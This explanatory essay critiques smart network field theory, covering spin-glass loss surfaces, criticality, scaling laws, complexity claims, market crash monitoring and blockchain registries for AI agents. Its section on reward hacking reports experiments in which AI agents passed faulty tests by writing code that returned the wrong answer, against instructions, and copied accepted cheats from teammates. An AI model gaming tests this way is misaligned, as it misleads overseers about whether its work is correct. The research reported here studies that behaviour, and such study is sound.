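Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and in 2015 they posed removing them as an open problem. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) lists seven of these assumptions and derives a more realistic loss function using only some of them. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extends the connection to networks with shortcuts between layers, which create paths of different lengths, so the matching spin glass mixes several values of p. Both papers appeared before the 2018 preprint, which presents the spin glass result without stating its assumptions.

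Mathematicians have kept parts of the spin-glass model. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the calculation beyond ReLU but described the original assumptions as very strong. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that the predicted arrangement of critical points appears in many applications, even though some of the assumptions fail. It also describes work showing that regions of low loss can be connected by paths between different settings of the weights. This is an important difference from a spin glass, which has high barriers between its minima.

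Real networks also differ from spin glasses in the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply it bends in each direction at a given point. For a spin glass, a histogram of these curvatures forms a semicircle. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), a doctoral thesis, reports that real networks have a few very large curvatures and a great many close to zero. It also questions whether the location of the minima matters to training, which is far too short to explore them, and cites some evidence that it doesn't. Many researchers now use spin glasses as a simple setting for studying gradient descent, without claiming that networks are spin glasses.

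The spin glass theory was wrong in important ways, but it had explicit assumptions that others could remove and a predicted curve they could compare with measurements. Swan and dos Santos adopted its vocabulary but gave no such assumptions or curve.

### Physics that makes predictions

Other physicists have had more success. Roberts and Yaida also use effective theory in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book based on research with Boris Hanin, but they apply it to the equations of actual networks.

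A simple calculation of this kind concerns signals in an untrained ReLU network. Suppose each unit receives n inputs and its weights are random, with average zero and variance C/n. A ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero, which halves their mean square. If K is the mean square of the signal entering one layer of ReLUs, the value entering the next is

K_next = (C/2)K

The signal fades with depth if C is below 2 and explodes if C is above 2. After 50 layers, K is 0.5 per cent of its original value if C = 1.8 and about 117 times its original value if C = 2.2. At C = 2 the signal keeps its size, and programmers commonly start ReLU networks with this value.

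Criticality is useful here because one number describes millions of weights, and an engineer can calculate its critical value and set it before training. The formula is exact only on average. Individual networks fluctuate around it, and the fluctuations grow with the ratio of depth to width, so Roberts and Yaida can also estimate when the simple theory stops working. The preprint's four-step recipe doesn't include such an estimate.

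Predicting how a trained language model performs is much harder. Engineers have long known that a model's loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training text, but they had to measure the exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two properties of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) fades with the distance between them. The other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text.

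A rough argument shows why these could be enough. Suppose correlations fade with distance d as d^(−β). With P tokens of training text, the random noise in a measured correlation is about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If the remaining benefit of a longer context shrinks as d^(−γ), the avoidable part of the loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). With β = 1 and γ = 0.3, for example, ten times as much text would reduce that part by about 29 per cent.

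Cagnetta and colleagues predicted scaling exponents for language models without fitting any free parameters to the models' results. They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on a collection of simple stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the measured scaling closely matched their predictions. Theirs was the first theory to predict these exponents for modern language models trained on real text. It covers only the case where the amount of data, not the size of the model, limits performance.

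*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that results like these are developing into a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory whose calculations closely predict experimental results. If so, Swan and dos Santos were right to expect physics to help explain deep learning. But the successful work uses quantities that researchers can calculate or measure, such as C, β and γ, and does not rely on treating error rate as a temperature.

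### Descriptions that have dated

Swan and dos Santos write that deep learning networks have five to seven layers on average. That was already low for leading systems in 2018, since Microsoft researchers had trained a 152-layer image network in 2015. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 48 layers, and the largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 126. Both are transformers, which have largely replaced the long short-term memory networks that the preprint uses to link scales. Those networks never fitted that role well, because they carry information along a sequence and not between levels of description.

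Swan and dos Santos also find it unclear how deep learning could go beyond recognising objects. As evidence, they say that AlphaGo had to learn each Atari game from scratch. AlphaGo played Go, and a different DeepMind system learned the Atari games. Their point about separate training was fair at the time, but in 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. A language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions with one set of weights. Many deep learning systems also now search the web and act on it, whereas the preprint described them as isolated from the internet.

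### Could smart networks change P versus NP?

In the preprint's boldest claim, Swan and dos Santos suggest that smart networks escape the usual limits of time and space, so researchers might recast the whole system of computational complexity classes, which includes P and NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. For the hardest problems in NP, the worst-case time of every known method grows faster than any fixed power.

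Adding machines doesn't do this. Searching every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, steps. If 10,000 machines, about as many as Bitcoin had nodes in 2018, divided the search perfectly, each would still have about 10²⁶ steps, which would take about four billion years at a billion steps per second. Each additional choice doubles the work, so fourteen more would use up the whole benefit of having 10,000 machines. Bitcoin's nodes don't divide their work this way, since every full node repeats the same checks.

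A larger network only raises the limit on problem size. At 10²¹ steps per second, roughly the rate of Bitcoin miners' guesses in 2025, the search would take about 40 years. With 120 choices, it would take about 42 million years. P and NP describe how the work grows with the problem's size, not how long a particular computer takes. If the number of machines grows only as a fixed power of that size, one computer can simulate them all, and the slowdown is also a fixed power of the size, so P stays the same. Hidden layers don't change this either, because an ordinary computer can carry out every multiplication and addition in a neural network.

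Bryngelson and colleagues, whose paper is the basis for Swan and dos Santos's account of folding, reach the opposite view on this question. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is among the hardest problems in NP, and they expect these computational limits to hold for all natural systems, including proteins and brains. Natural proteins either fold into a shape that doesn't have the lowest energy or belong to the small fraction of sequences that are easy to fold. Airlines similarly avoid a hard scheduling problem by routing flights through a hub. Training a neural network also becomes manageable because a good solution is enough.

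## How would the theory govern autonomous systems, and has it been taken up?

Swan and dos Santos want smart network field theory to characterise, monitor and control networks. In the 2018 preprint, they illustrate all three aims with a flash crash, a sudden fall in prices that trading programs make worse. An operator would measure how strongly the nodes are coupled, meaning how much one trading program's actions affect the others. A signal called "CrashWatch" would warn that the market was approaching a critical point. Trading bots would then be paid for helping to avoid the crash.

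### From measuring a market to steadying it

Coupling can be measured as the average number of further trades, n, that each trade triggers. A trade made in response to outside news then leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) trades, including itself. This total is 2 if n = 0.5, 10 if n = 0.9 and 100 if n = 0.99, and it grows without limit as n approaches 1. Cowan's theory of the brain has the same threshold, where each spike triggers one more.

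In 2012, Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette estimated n for US stock-index futures and found that it had risen from about 0.3 in 1998 to at least 0.7 from 2007. Stephen Hardiman and colleagues then allowed for slower reactions between trades and found that n had been close to 1 all along. If they are right, the market is always near its critical point, so detecting that it is near that point provides little warning.

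A monitor could instead watch for the slower recovery and larger fluctuations that a system shows near a critical point. But in the simple model of recovery described earlier, an observer needs about 50 recovery times to estimate the size of the fluctuations (their variance) to within 20 per cent. If a market recovers in ten seconds, the estimate takes about eight minutes. If recovery slows to a minute, it takes 50 minutes, longer than the whole crash of May 2010. The measurement therefore slows down as the system nears the critical point, when the operator most needs it. This is one reason a warning might come too late, a possibility that Swan and dos Santos concede.

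False alarms are another difficulty. A year of US share trading has about 98,000 minutes, so a monitor that raised a false alarm in one minute out of a thousand would raise about 98 a year.

Paying the bots could be expensive. If there is an even chance of a 5 per cent fall, a bot holding $10 million of shares faces an expected loss of $250,000. Its owner would want at least that much not to sell, and many other owners would want payment at the same time. A public warning might start the crash, because each owner would gain by selling before the others.

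Exchanges have a simpler tool, the trading pause. During the 2010 crash, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The software followed a fixed rule about price jumps, not a theory of the whole market. An exchange can impose a pause because it runs the market, but a public blockchain usually has no such operator, so incentives might be more useful there.

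### Licences for "deep thinkers"

Swan and dos Santos propose deep learning chains, which use deep learning to recognise things and a blockchain to authorise and record actions. For example, a delivery drone might use a neural network to find a landing place. A smart contract could check that the drone has permission to land there, and the blockchain would record what the network identified and what the drone did. After an accident, investigators would have a record that the drone's owner couldn't secretly change.

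But the record would be only as accurate as the network's output. If the network misclassified a playground as an empty lot, the blockchain would store that error. A car travelling at 100 km/h also covers about 28 metres every second, so even a blockchain much faster than Bitcoin would be too slow to approve an emergency stop. The car would need permission in advance for a whole class of actions, or would have to record them afterwards, and neither arrangement would catch a bad decision as it happened.

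The proposals also include a Deep Thinkers Registry for advanced AI systems and a Computational Ethics Review Board, which would review the systems' licences every year. These measures are closer to ordinary regulation than to physics. A developer can replace a model's weights or instructions in an afternoon, so the board would need a rule for which changes require a new review before the next yearly one. It would also need criteria for refusing a licence.

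### Could consensus "enact Friendly AI"?

In 2017, Swan made the larger claim that network consensus could "enact Friendly AI". Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AI that reliably benefits humanity. In Swan's proposal, the network would validate only transactions from agents in good standing, so an agent that needed computing power, data or money from others would have a reason to behave well.

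Consensus settles only whether a transaction follows the network's rules. A Bitcoin node checks that a payment has a valid signature and that nobody has already spent the coins. A payment for server time passes these checks whether the buyer is planning medical research or fraud. The network could add a rule about good standing, but then someone would have to decide which agents qualify. Consensus can make thousands of computers apply that decision consistently, even if the decision is bad.

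An agent can also do harm without making a transaction on the ledger. It might deceive someone by email or break into a computer. If it needed to buy something, it could persuade a person, or another agent in good standing, to pay.

Reputation is the remaining safeguard, and there is now evidence about how well it works. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) drafted *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. One of its three registries gives each agent an identifier, another collects feedback from clients, and the third records independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might rerun a job and lose a deposit if its report was false. The checks are meant to become stricter as the stakes rise, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis.

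This resembles the Deep Thinkers Registry, but the draft doesn't mention Swan and cites experiments already under way in the blockchain industry as its basis. Anyone can register an agent, and no board grants or withdraws licences. The nearest equivalent to Swan's board is in another version of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, which includes "trusted judges" among the possible validators.

The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and on two other blockchains days later. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on the three blockchains up to 13 May.

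| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers showing signs of coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews after removal of the suspect ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

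The registry forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can open another account and do so from there. At the median cost, a thousand fake reviews would cost $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base. More than 98 per cent of reviews include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026), which draws on the same research. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the reputation registry, as deployed, can't function as a trust signal. The system was only a few months old, and the validation registry, which is meant to provide the stronger checks, hadn't launched. Still, a network that relied on these scores would exclude an honest newcomer more easily than a dishonest owner who could buy fake reviews for a few dollars.

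Swan's idea is easier to defend as a way to limit damage. An identifier can help investigators find whoever is responsible for an agent, if someone has verified the link between the two. Under the ERC-8004 draft, nobody can delete the pointers on the blockchain, so an owner can't erase an agent's history. However, De Rossi and colleagues leave users to check that the web domain in the registry belongs to the agent.

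Limits on resources can work even when nobody knows what an agent intends. *AgentValve* describes a way to authorise payments in which agents extend limited capacity to one another. With this method, an attacker can't raise the total that honest agents extend to a group by adding fake members, even if nobody detects the fakes. If that total is $500, for instance, it stays at $500 after the attacker opens a thousand more accounts inside the group.

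Registration doesn't require a blockchain, either. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to register most high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in a central database before putting them on the market. The database covers products and the companies responsible for them, not every running copy, and it doesn't approve transactions. Also in 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual running copies, so that someone dealing with an agent could look up its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. There is no evidence that either the database or the identifiers came from Swan's proposals.

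### When approval spreads cheating

Swan's claim also assumes that a network's approval will encourage good behaviour. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, approval often had the opposite effect. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating. In 17 experiments, 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A typical cheat was to write code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

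Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted. An automatic check marked any code that passed the visible tests as accepted.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed the label. Accurate validation helped, but the example itself also influenced the agents. In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 68 per cent when they were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that could then see the cheat still cheated.

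Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread. If the blockchain held the code itself, nobody could remove them, because the ledger is permanent. ERC-8004 partly avoids this problem by storing large files elsewhere and keeping only pointers and fingerprints on the blockchain, so whoever hosts a file can take it down.

A theory of smart networks would have to explain results like those of the largest experiment, in which Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least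 one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

This partly resembles Cowan's neurons, with cheating in place of firing. But some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so an honest network doesn't necessarily stay honest. Like blockchain nodes that restart on their own, such agents would rule out the sharp transition of directed percolation. Honest neighbours also had an effect, which a model that counted only cheating neighbours would leave out. In a separate experiment, only 2 of 314 agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14 per cent did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

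The strength of the coupling also depends on which AI model the agents use. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44 per cent in the first row is much higher than the 7 per cent for agents working alone, apparently because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So a map of who can read whose work would not be enough to predict how far cheating spreads.

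Cheating didn't always last. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate test, among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39 and 32 per cent. So a theory would also need to include the agents' memory.

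Warnings gave operators some control. When the honest agents planted in the networks warned others about the faulty test, 12 per cent cheated after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. Warnings worked less well once a cheat had been approved. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. An operator would therefore do better to warn agents before the system approves a cheat.

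The study doesn't establish a phase transition, because Vaid didn't gradually vary connection strength to look for a threshold. Cheating reached more agents in networks with random links than in clustered ones (34 against 26 per cent), but the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Vaid explains the results mainly through research on social norms and doesn't cite Swan.

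### Reception and later work

No independent researcher appears to have published a review, test or application of smart network field theory. nLab lists the 2020 book but does not assess it.

Horst Treiblmaier, a professor of international management at Modul University Vienna, called the book "an intellectual tour de force" in a publisher's endorsement, which is not an independent review. He praised its account of how quantum phenomena might lead to new computing applications but didn't discuss whether the field theory works. Swan had submitted a chapter to a volume he edited, a common kind of connection in academic publishing.

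Swan, dos Santos and Witte have continued to develop the approach themselves. In 2022, they published *Quantum Computing for the Brain* with the neurophysiologist Mikhail Lebedev. None of its chapter titles mentions smart network field theory, but its "AdS/Brain Correspondence" closely parallels the "AdS/Smart Network Correspondence" of the 2020 book. Treiblmaier endorsed this book too. Tad Hogg, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, described its links between the brain and physics as "metaphorical connections" that might provide tools for research. In 2024, Swan returned to the original subject with a talk on "crypto field theory".

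In *Math Agents*, Swan, Kido and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that nobody had tested the AdS/Brain theory experimentally. As a step towards using it, they converted 947 equations from ten papers, and genetic variants linked to Alzheimer's and similar diseases, into embeddings. These are lists of numbers that let a computer plot similar items close together. They plotted equations from the AdS/CFT correspondence beside the Alzheimer's variants but couldn't readily tell how the two were related. Even if the points had been close together, this would have shown only that the software encoded them similarly, not that the equations predicted anything about the disease.

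*Math Agents* is more careful than the 2018 preprint in two respects. Swan and colleagues distinguish normalisation from renormalisation, which the preprint confused in its account of softmax. They also write that the intermediate levels of a biological system affect one another in unpredictable ways, so understanding the system isn't as simple as adding up particles to get a temperature.
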